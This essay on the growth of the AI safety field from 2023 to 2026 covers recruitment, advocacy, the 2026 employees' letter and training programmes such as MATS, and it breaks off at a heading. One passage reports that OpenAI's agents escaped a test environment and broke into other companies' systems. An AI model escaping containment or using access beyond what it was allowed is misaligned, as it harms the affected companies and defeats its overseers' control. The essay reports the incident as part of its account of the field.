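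A sceptical commenter reasoned that if 30 people worked at the offices full-time and would each be a third less productive elsewhere, the offices added the equivalent of ten people. The commenter claimed that the same money could support several times as many new researchers in Europe. Pace doubted this, replying that it is easy to find people who will accept money but much harder to get them to do specific, difficult things. He thought free resources worked well only where good teams and good incentives already existed.

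Others thought the field was far too small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities, and puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people. Its complaint about quality is close to Habryka's. It describes most existing work as too theoretical, only vaguely relevant or likely to fail on systems more capable than people, but the remedy it suggests is more serious work on the central problem. *PSA* likewise claims that almost nobody in the field works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, without taking a view on whether that is good or bad. Low average quality can therefore be a reason either to select more strictly or to recruit different people.

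Nate Soares of MIRI gave a reason why even excellent recruits might add little. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, which he posted on 21 February 2023, he observed that each new researcher with a strong vision tended to start in a new direction. Such researchers would stack if several of them could solve the same problem much sooner by working together. Soares suspected that leading this kind of research takes a strong intuition about where to look. There are many possible places, and a person with one intuition can't easily work from someone else's. Assistants and operations staff might make one leader about twice as fast, but a second leader would usually pursue a different direction.

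Like Ord's point about serial depth, this implies that adding many talented people late may not make up for a late start. It is a reason to expect less benefit from growth, but it doesn't show that growth does harm.

How much less depends on whether the directions take similar amounts of time. The table below gives the expected wait for the first success, assuming that each leader starts a separate direction on the same day, every direction eventually succeeds, and each takes 20 years on average.

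| Time each direction takes | 1 leader | 4 leaders | 20 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Anywhere from 10 to 30 years, all equally likely | 20 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| Success equally likely in any year, however long the work has lasted | 20 years | 5 years | 1 year |

In the first row, extra leaders save no time, which is the worst case for recruitment. In the last row, 20 leaders finish 20 times as fast as one, even though they never work together. The third pattern is surely too optimistic for a problem with many steps, but a wide search can be useful even under the second. Trying several directions also helps if some will fail completely. Ten independent directions that each have a 10% chance of success give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9^10).

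Developers may also be able to combine results from researchers who don't work together. If one researcher finds a better way to train language models and another finds a way to check the models' reasoning, a developer can use both methods on the same model. This objection fails if the two methods depend on incompatible kinds of AI, or if each removes only the easy part of the danger.

Christiano's history of RLHF is a possible counterexample from practice, because it describes at least two people with different long-term goals who shared a first step and built on each other's work. Christiano wanted to use RLHF as a step towards iterated amplification, in which people supervise a model with help from other AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, had a different long-term idea, debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, and Christiano took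 over that team when Irving left for DeepMind. Ryan Lowe later led the effort to use the results in products, and Jan Leike took over from Christiano in 2021.

The example does not show that more people made the work fast. Christiano wrote that his two early schedules for language models had been about 2.5 times too optimistic, and the team's first project with them took until 2019. Whether the example counts against Soares depends on the earlier dispute, because someone who thinks RLHF does not address the hard part of alignment will see only good engineering in it.

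## 2023 to 2026: from avoiding publicity to seeking it

Soares suspected that adding researchers would do little to speed up a solution to alignment. Another way to improve the odds is to allow more time to find one. Only governments and AI companies can do that, and they are more likely to if voters or employees demand it. Before 2023, few people in the field had tried to create that demand, and many thought trying would be a mistake.

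### Why people kept quiet

One worry was that publicity would attract people who wanted to build AI. Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity is also saying that it could become very powerful, and two of OpenAI's founders had recommended *Superintelligence*. Another was that AI would become a partisan subject, and politicians would oppose a safety law because of who else supported it. People also feared that the public would first hear a crude version of the argument, such as one about killer robots, and that nobody could correct it afterwards. Vaughan had described this risk in general terms in 2017, in the fidelity model.

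*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, collected further objections to campaigns to slow AI down. A slowdown might hold back the most careful companies and countries and let reckless ones win. Campaigning for one would offend the people building AI, whose friendship helped safety researchers influence their companies. And it seemed nearly impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone everyone else. Grace agreed with another writer that the topic had become a "quasi-taboo".

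She thought the field had a double standard. People who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI dismissed international coordination as too ambitious. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and strep A vaccines. US regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Her list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI, where several rich companies are racing one another.

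### What ChatGPT and the letters of 2023 changed

The worry about attracting builders depends on how many people would otherwise not learn about AI's potential. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, and one in 10,000 of those who first learn from it how powerful AI may become decides to build AI. If the idea is new to all of them, the campaign creates 100 builders. If 90% already know because of ChatGPT, it creates 10, but a million people still hear about the danger.

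ChatGPT's fame did less to ease the other two worries, since a famous subject can still become partisan or become tied to a bad slogan. But staying quiet could no longer prevent either, because companies and politicians were going to talk about AI anyway.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A supporter of the letter later recalled that people in the field had advised against it. In the following week, the polling company YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Another group repeated the poll and found 51% support. Developers did not pause, but the polls weakened the belief that ordinary people would find the idea absurd.

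In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newcomers could now raise the subject without seeming eccentric, which made recruitment easier.

Governments also began to employ people in AI safety. Britain set up its institute in 2023, and it accounts for about 7% of McAleese's count for 2025. Philanthropists did not have to pay for those jobs, so political support became another way to enlarge the field. It is hard to tell how much the two letters contributed, because governments might have set up the institutes in response to ChatGPT alone.

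### Elmore's case for public advocacy

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, set out the most detailed argument for campaigning. She wanted a worldwide, indefinite halt to developing the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. She divided political work into an inside game (taking jobs in companies or advising officials) and an outside game (putting pressure on those institutions). AI safety had concentrated almost entirely on the inside game.

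Elmore had come from animal advocacy, where she had seen working with companies and campaigning against them support each other. The Good Food Institute praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in meat grown without slaughter, while the Humane League ran campaigns against the same company. Companies agree more readily to a moderate request when the alternative is a fight with someone more radical. Elmore expected that an AI evaluator would likewise get access to a company's models more easily if the public was demanding inspections.

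She also argued that advocacy could grow without taking people away from research, because it needs different skills, costs little and can start at once. She had not worked on AI safety herself until she began advocating a pause. If she was right, the mentor bottleneck did not apply to advocacy.

She also thought a demand for a pause was hard to misunderstand in a harmful way. "Align AI" means little to most voters, and companies can interpret "regulate AI" in ways that suit them. A pause would make companies prove that their products were safe, instead of leaving critics to prove that they were dangerous.

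Elmore took the danger of partisanship seriously. She imagined that if Donald Trump announced he wanted to "Pause AI", his opponents would reject the idea overnight. She proposed building a broad coalition, and thought AI would become political whether or not the field took part. She also acknowledged that if a pause limits computing power while training methods keep improving, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. To address this, she suggested raising the limit in small scheduled steps.

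In September 2023 Holly Elmore and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, attended a protest at Meta's San Francisco building against "irreversible proliferation". They recount it with jacobjacob in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Polls had shown that most Americans were sympathetic, but few became activists, and protests were still small in 2026.

### MIRI turns to the public

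MIRI's change of direction was more surprising, because it had been one of the most selective and secretive groups in the field. MIRI (2024) explained in its strategy update that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years away.

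The public's reaction had also surprised MIRI's leaders. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders still thought that political efforts would very probably fail, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to work.

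MIRI's communications strategy (2024) aims to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. MIRI's communications manager rejected advice to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. She wrote that many other groups already took that approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She also believed that a mild message would never produce laws as drastic as MIRI wanted.

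The main product of this strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Few arguments in the field had been put to the public so bluntly. The book was for general readers, and MIRI had planned to accompany it with a detailed online reference covering the complications it would leave out. This partly addressed the fidelity problem, but only for readers who go on to the reference.

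MIRI remained selective under the new strategy. It wanted excellent writers who used only valid arguments and shared its outlook, and it found few. It hoped eventually to hire good writers and teach them about AI risk, which it thought was easier than teaching people already convinced of the risk to write well. In 2012, Muehlhauser had reasoned the same way about mathematicians. MIRI also did not grow much after the change. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, near the bottom of its spending range for 2019 to 2023.

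Lisa, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them from the same background. The reader wanted more people with different ideas to try before anyone concluded that research would fail.

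### The costs to access and accuracy

Critics of campaigning feared that the field would lose its access to officials. Trevor Levin, posting as tlevin in *tlevin's shortform*, argued in 2024 that a radical demand can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable to busy policymakers, who rely on signs of credibility. He regularly heard "bombing datacenters" cited as an example of an extreme proposal. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's article, which proposed that governments be willing to enforce an international ban by air strike, but many people remembered the bombing and not the treaty it was meant to enforce.

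Levin preferred small gains that are hard to reverse. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report information about their most advanced models. The order would give the government an office and experienced staff, which a later law could expand. He thought trying for the ideal policy despite low odds made sense if only about three years remained. With five years, he thought it was better to make a small gain in 2024 and another in 2026.

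Two replies disputed his account of Washington. Someone with long experience there pointed out that Congress now passes few bills and that those tend to be large, so a small request has no special advantage. The other writer had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None had mentioned radical ideas, and the writer concluded that advocates do more damage by being rude, ignorant of procedure or unclear about what they want. This is useful evidence, but it may leave out policymakers who refuse to meet groups they consider extreme. Levin's example also became weaker when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which showed that small gains can be easy to reverse too.

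Campaigning can also make people less accurate. Campaigners have reasons to leave out doubts, and allies who care mainly about jobs or copyright may expect them to support claims they don't believe. A reader of MIRI's strategy update raised a related concern about relying entirely on the claim that alignment is extremely hard. If researchers then seemed to make progress, real or not, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

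A public movement also has little control over who joins it, whereas a research organisation can turn down a worrying applicant. In 2026 Transformer reported that a man linked to a violent attack had apparently posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group whose US branch Elmore founded. PauseAI condemned the attack. Almost anyone can join a public chat server, but opponents may still hold the whole movement responsible for what a participant does.

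### What 17 experts regretted

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI. He asked each of them what big mistakes the AI safety community had made or was making.

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
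| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Underrating public outreach and policy | 3 |

The experts meant several things by insularity. Some thought the field had been too quick to dismiss people who worked on bias and other present harms, although both groups wanted independent audits and more testing. Others said that it published too much on its own forums and so missed out on reviewers and talent from universities, or that it ignored social science and put newcomers off with jargon. Elmore, one of the 17, suspected that some of this insularity, which others would have called selectivity, was deliberate. She recalled people in AI safety complaining about too many stupid or irrational newcomers.

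The experts disagreed about publicity. Four of them thought some public voices were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the field was too afraid of phrases such as "AI might take over". Richard Ngo worried that outsiders saw a movement that sought money and influence, kept secrets and recruited high-school students. He wanted the movement to earn legitimacy by explaining the risks openly.

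A sample of 17 can show that some senior people held these opinions, but not how common the opinions were. Even if McLean had chosen the 17 at random, the 95% interval for an opinion held by eight of them would run from about 23% to 72% of the field. For an opinion held by three, it would run from about 4% to 43%. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the table is only weak evidence of which opinions were more common.

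The sample was not random either. McLean looked for senior people with varied opinions whom he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several experts criticised the organisation. He also warned that the interviews did not all cover the same topics, so the 14 people who did not mention public outreach may have agreed with the three who did.

### Small teams and public attention

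The attention of 2023 faded, and by early 2026 some campaigners thought the main problem was that most people had never heard the argument. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, complained that policy groups worried about being persuasive and respectable when most politicians and voters did not know what superintelligence was. He started the campaign in which ControlAI, a British group, approaches politicians directly. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, similarly concluded from about 30 conversations, mostly in Britain, that too few people worked in public-facing advocacy.

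ControlAI's results suggest that the field can gain political support without a mass movement. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. That is over 30 per staff member, though a public endorsement is much less risky for a politician than a vote against the party. The same essay recommends opening with more familiar harms when the aim is to get the public to act. It also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The common fear that such stories distract people from immediate harms therefore seems to be unfounded.

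Attention returned in July 2026 because of an accident. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the hack had reopened the Overton window, and warned that it would not stay open forever. One person replied that the hack was the first AI development his mother had heard of.

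### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed it (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also begun to talk about slowing down. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

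The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, since no company could safely slow down alone.

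Soares thought the wording was too soft. He objected that the statement opened by promising a "dramatically better future" when experts disagreed about whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2% to 20% or above 90%. He also wanted it to mention stopping before automated research went out of control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and reprinted both texts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop". The organisers had accepted a vaguer message in return for wider support, the trade-off Vaughan had warned about. In this case, the audience included people who could act on the message directly.

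It is unclear how much credit campaigners deserve. The hack alarmed many employees, and in June Anthropic had published its own warning about AI systems that improve themselves. Years of public argument may have prepared people to see these events as dangerous, but the timing suggests the events mattered more than any campaign.

If the field consists of people who do safety work, the signatories should not count as growth. If each of the 1,324 spent an hour on the statement, together they contributed about 0.7 of one person's working year. Most of them probably had jobs outside safety. One count on the first evening recorded 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In March, Glass.ai had found only 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI combined. Even if all 373 had signed, about two-thirds of the 1,095 signatures would have come from other people. Some signatories were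 still trying to make AI more capable. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder.

The signatories do count as growth in public support, and their positions give them unusual power. The 1,095 made up only about 4% of the companies' 26,259 employees on LinkedIn, but they included people who help decide what others work on. They did not ask their employers to move staff to safety, but if the three companies moved 1% of their employees, the field would gain about 260 people, almost a quarter of McAleese's total for 2025.

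## 2023 to 2026: larger training programmes and the dispute over whom to recruit

Companies can move existing staff to safety work more easily than outsiders can enter the field, because those staff already have salaries and managers. Outsiders need someone to hire them, and by 2023 some employers saw far more promising applicants than jobs. Since then, much of the debate over growth has been about which people the field needs and who will employ them.

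### More applicants than jobs

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly to make use of the people who wanted to join them. He had recently started his own, Apollo Research, and admitted that this biased him. He thought the applicants in its hiring round at the time could probably staff a handful of new organisations.

He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covered those who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher one included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. The size of the surplus therefore depended largely on how much training employers were willing to provide. He wrote that employers in most industries expect little from new staff for the first couple of months, while AI safety organisations could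 insist on people who were useful from the first day, which was convenient for the organisations but bad for the field.

Many of those left out turned to independent research on short grants. Hobbhahn considered this a poor substitute, because few people with families or established careers would accept the risk.

Hobbhahn argued for speed by comparing the field with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. He reasoned that if alignment was as hard as either, the field would have to become roughly a thousand times larger. To do that by 2040, it would need to grow tenfold every five years, or 58% a year. He expected very capable AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to come early, so he preferred tenfold every two years, or 216% a year. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply that the field grew by about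 40% a year. The comparison is a weak guide to how many researchers the field needs, because most people on those projects built and ran things that far fewer people had designed.

Hobbhahn also answered the objection that too few people could lead research. He thought a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, and that its leaders would learn from their mistakes. He accepted that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but said that many capable mentors worked at large companies and had little reason to supervise newcomers. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn to supervise. In the earlier model of mentoring, this would shorten the wait before a researcher can train others.

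He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, at most $1.5 million per group. If a group failed, its members could apply elsewhere with more experience. The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise have no safety job, and weaker for a founder who leaves a post in which they already trained others.

### What technical teams asked for

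The training programme MATS, formerly SERI MATS, asked employers directly. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They divided researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano is one of their examples.
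- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Their main example is Ethan Perez.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
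| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's idea, so it needs people to carry out that idea and has little need for a second visionary. Once it has around 20 staff, the founders can no longer manage everyone themselves. Few organisations of any size wanted more Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

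A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. This objection is compatible with the table. Many interviewees had wanted something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, and yams estimated that each manager allows a team to take on five to ten more Iterators. A team that needs far more Iterators than managers may therefore be unable to hire any Iterators until it finds another manager.

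Another reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Relying on existing organisations' answers is a serious limitation, because Hobbhahn's proposal depended on people who could start new ones. The MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

MATS decided to favour Iterators and to avoid selecting against Amplifiers. It found Iterators the easiest to identify, train and place in jobs. Its research phase lasted ten weeks, so it preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". A programme that chooses people this way can fill existing jobs well but does less for people whose ideas need years to develop.

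### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the field was already rewarding the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, he argued that most researchers had settled on problems that were easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

Wentworth imagined two graduates, Alice and Bob, with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small results. Wentworth thinks Bob's results bring nobody closer to safety, but Bob feels encouraged and funders can see that he has done something, so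 he stays.

The effect can be large even if newcomers start out evenly divided. Suppose 50 people begin on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and at each renewal 90% of the first group and 30% of the second continue. The table shows the result of these invented rates after three renewals and compares two remedies.

| Policy | Left on easy problems | Left on hard problems | Share on hard problems |
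|---|---|---|---|
| Three renewals | 36 | 1 | 4% |
| Three renewals, with recruits to hard problems who continue 70% of the time | 36 | 17 | 32% |
| Grants three times as long, so only one renewal | 45 | 15 | 25% |

Wentworth chose the remedy in the second row. He believed that most people flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to begin, and then find a reason to work on something easier. He thought physicists were less likely to do this because they had more mathematical tools to borrow from. In his view, recruits needed roughly the knowledge of a "physics postdoc", though not the credentials, and he had only an undergraduate degree himself. He criticised effective altruism's student groups for recruiting fairly ordinary science students, and wanted the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

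Wentworth's account of recruitment was the easiest part of his argument to check. MATS replied under *The Field of AI Alignment* that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups had brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. These figures are strong evidence against Wentworth's explanation in the case of MATS. They don't refute his model of selection, since an experienced engineer on a short grant also has to show results.

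Leo Gao, another researcher, questioned whether easy problems were a distraction. Some experts on language had dismissed neural networks as imitating the surface of intelligence, and many academics had ignored GPT-2, yet that work led to much more capable systems. Gao thought interpretability might turn out the same way. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This was a substantial exception to his criticism, and it means the disagreement was partly about timelines.

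Others doubted the remedy. One commenter thought that people had wasted as much effort by persisting with unpromising theories as by choosing easy problems. If so, longer grants could also keep people working on unpromising theories. Another argued that the most important quality was a willingness to remain confused, perhaps for years, which a physics degree does not guarantee. A third pointed out that funders would struggle to choose between such people, because both good and bad work could appear to produce nothing for a long time.

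A doctoral student in physics wrote that they wanted to help but had no ideas of their own yet, and feared that applying to MATS would lead to the kind of work Wentworth criticised. Some readers still recommended MATS for its mentors and its overview of the field, while one warned that it would use up the student's motivation and add pressure to follow fashionable projects. In a reply, MATS agreed that some researchers should have one or two years of unconditional funding. Selecting researchers strictly achieves little if their next funder expects a paper within six months.

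### Managers and policy staff

Another common complaint by 2025 was that the field trained too many would-be researchers and too few people for other roles. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for non-research roles. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay had won a place on a selective fellowship for school-leavers, then spent six months applying to further programmes without success.

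He mainly argued that research fellowships had become the usual way to prove commitment. An employer looking for a manager might prefer a former MATS participant to someone with a business degree and years of management experience, partly because the MATS participant seemed more dedicated to safety. Employers in the field would then choose many of their managers, advocates and policy staff from people who had first passed a test of research ability.

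A commenter who had done a lot of hiring replied to Clay that they would indeed choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not teach a career manager enough technical knowledge to decide which projects mattered. A former civil servant reported the same experience.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) takes the opposite view on research managers, suggesting that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well without being great researchers. Both views can be right if organisations divide the work. According to a comment by yams, Google DeepMind separates people managers from research leads, so it can hire people managers who don't have to choose the experiments. A team of ten may not be able to afford both, which strengthens the commenter's case at small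 organisations.

A reader of Clay's post pointed out another reason operations jobs are hard for beginners to get. Bad operations work can damage the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

Experience doesn't always help people enter the field, either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations. Although the field had been asking for people like them, they found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. The interviewers found most of them through an earlier article on the subject, so people who changed careers easily may be missing from the sample.

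Policy work needs experience that research programmes rarely provide. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and heard that many technically strong candidates did not understand how agencies, legislatures and regulation work in practice. The interviewees recommended placing trainees in government offices and think tanks. MATS cautioned that it had conducted fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

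### Kidd on founders and the fear of dilution

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the most ambitious version of this argument in late 2025. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he proposed making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. He wrote that the number of researchers entering jobs was growing by only 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in that time. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, and applications to take part were growing even faster. He therefore thought the field most needed founders and new training programmes to turn this interest into work.

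Kidd believed that the field discouraged founders. It gave researchers more status than founders and often better pay, and people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and sceptical, unlike most founders. He also accused grantmakers of holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, and mentioned an influential 2022 memo that had warned against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field. AI companies had since grown two- or threefold every year without worrying about dilution.

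He said he didn't really understand the fear of dilution. If outreach attracted weaker candidates, grantmakers and advanced programmes could turn them away, and websites could moderate their posts more strictly. Even if average quality fell, he expected the larger field to achieve more in total.

A critic in the comments gave two replies. The first was that the best-known founders to come out of AI safety had started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, so more founders could mean more companies racing to build dangerous systems. Kidd instead compared about 150 organisations that promoted safety with two recent start-ups from the field that sold training data to AI developers. But one company the size of OpenAI could have a larger effect, good or bad, than all 150, so the number of organisations doesn't settle whether more founders would help.

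The second reply was that filtering becomes harder as a field grows, because a larger field attracts the imitators MacAskill's commenter had predicted in 2022, and because the people it rejects may try to weaken its standards. The critic thought this was already happening at MATS, and claimed that the median participant had become worse over the last few cohorts and that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme.

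Kidd disputed this with MATS's own figures. The programme had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Mentors' ratings, scores on a programming test and job placements had all improved. He thought the critic had noticed a move from theory to experiments. Participants now spent less time reading about strategy and more time on machine learning, which he considered good.

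The acceptance rate is weak evidence for Kidd's case, as the critic pointed out, because a programme under pressure from imitators would also reject more people. MATS's figures imply about 90 applicants in 2022 and 2,300 in 2025, so the rate would have fallen steeply regardless of any change in the applicants' quality. The ratings are better evidence, but newer mentors may value different skills, so ratings by the same mentors over several years would be a fairer test.

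The two may have been measuring different things. MATS participants could have become better at machine learning while knowing less about existential risk. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that early recruits should care deeply about safety will see this as dilution, while an employer with many experiments to run will see it as an improvement.

### How far the programmes grew

MATS kept expanding during these arguments. The table combines figures from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The last row gives the numbers MATS announced in advance.

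| Summer cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The summer cohort grew by about 40% a year over four years, within the range that Kidd's goal requires, but it grew by only 22% from 2025 to 2026. A separate autumn cohort, from September to December 2026, adds places.

The shortage of mentors partly moved from training programmes to the organisations that were supposed to hire their graduates, much as Hobbhahn had feared. In the programmes, the number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, and MATS turned many away. It had 115 applications to mentor in summer 2025, and Kidd put the acceptance rate for winter 2026 at 27%. But managing a permanent employee takes far more time than supervising one fellow for a summer. In MATS's interviews of late 2025, employers were short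 of senior staff to supervise new hires, and some would take only people who needed very little help.

MATS changed whom it trained as well as how many. It added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn programme, more than two years after its first interviews had shown a shortage of Amplifiers. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. The 2025 interviews suggested that Connectors would become more valuable within two years, so a programme designed around current vacancies could quickly go out of date.

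MATS warned in the same report that an organisation can overwhelm its experienced staff by growing too quickly. Its expansion is consistent with that warning only if employers have room for the graduates. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and a later page gives a figure of 75% for those who finished before 2026. The fall could mean that jobs became harder to find, or only that recent graduates had had less time to look. Neither figure measures how many of these carefully selected graduates would have entered the field without MATS.

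Anthropic started with a smaller programme, a six-month pilot fellowship planned for 10 to 15 people working with the company's researchers. It later reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time, which would be at least five to seven people if the pilot was as large as planned. Anthropic planned to take more fellows in 2026.

By September 2026 the fellowship had five tracks, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers service. Applicants had to program well in Python but didn't need a doctorate or earlier machine learning experience. The tracks included AI safety, security, reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. The last two involve skills that also help a company build more capable models. The programme solves the employment problem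 for some newcomers, but it raises Habryka's old worry about supplying the leading companies with staff.

Philanthropists and governments paid for other training places. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy all supported MATS, and Britain's AI Security Institute was among the groups that worked with MATS fellows in summer 2026. A summer at MATS costs fairly little compared with a permanent job. The winter 2027 programme offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, so 120 fellows on these terms would cost about $5.2 million before housing, food and staff.

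Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, which plans to automate much of its research, shows that Kidd's complaint about cautious grantmakers does not apply to every young organisation. The same sum would pay for at least 106 of Hobbhahn's five-person groups, or more than 500 researchers, for a year.

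## 2025 to 2026: whether new recruits can contribute in time

Training programmes use money and mentors' time now to produce researchers later. The training lag, the time between recruiting someone and their first useful work, hardly matters if the field has decades. But if AI systems take over AI research within two years, a student with three years of a degree left will finish too late to contribute, and their supervisor could have spent the time on research. People who expect AI to advance this quickly therefore tend to prefer hiring someone who can start at once over recruiting someone who must first learn the subject. Their argument gained force during 2026, as a well-known group of forecasters moved its predicted dates earlier three times.

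### The forecasts of 2026

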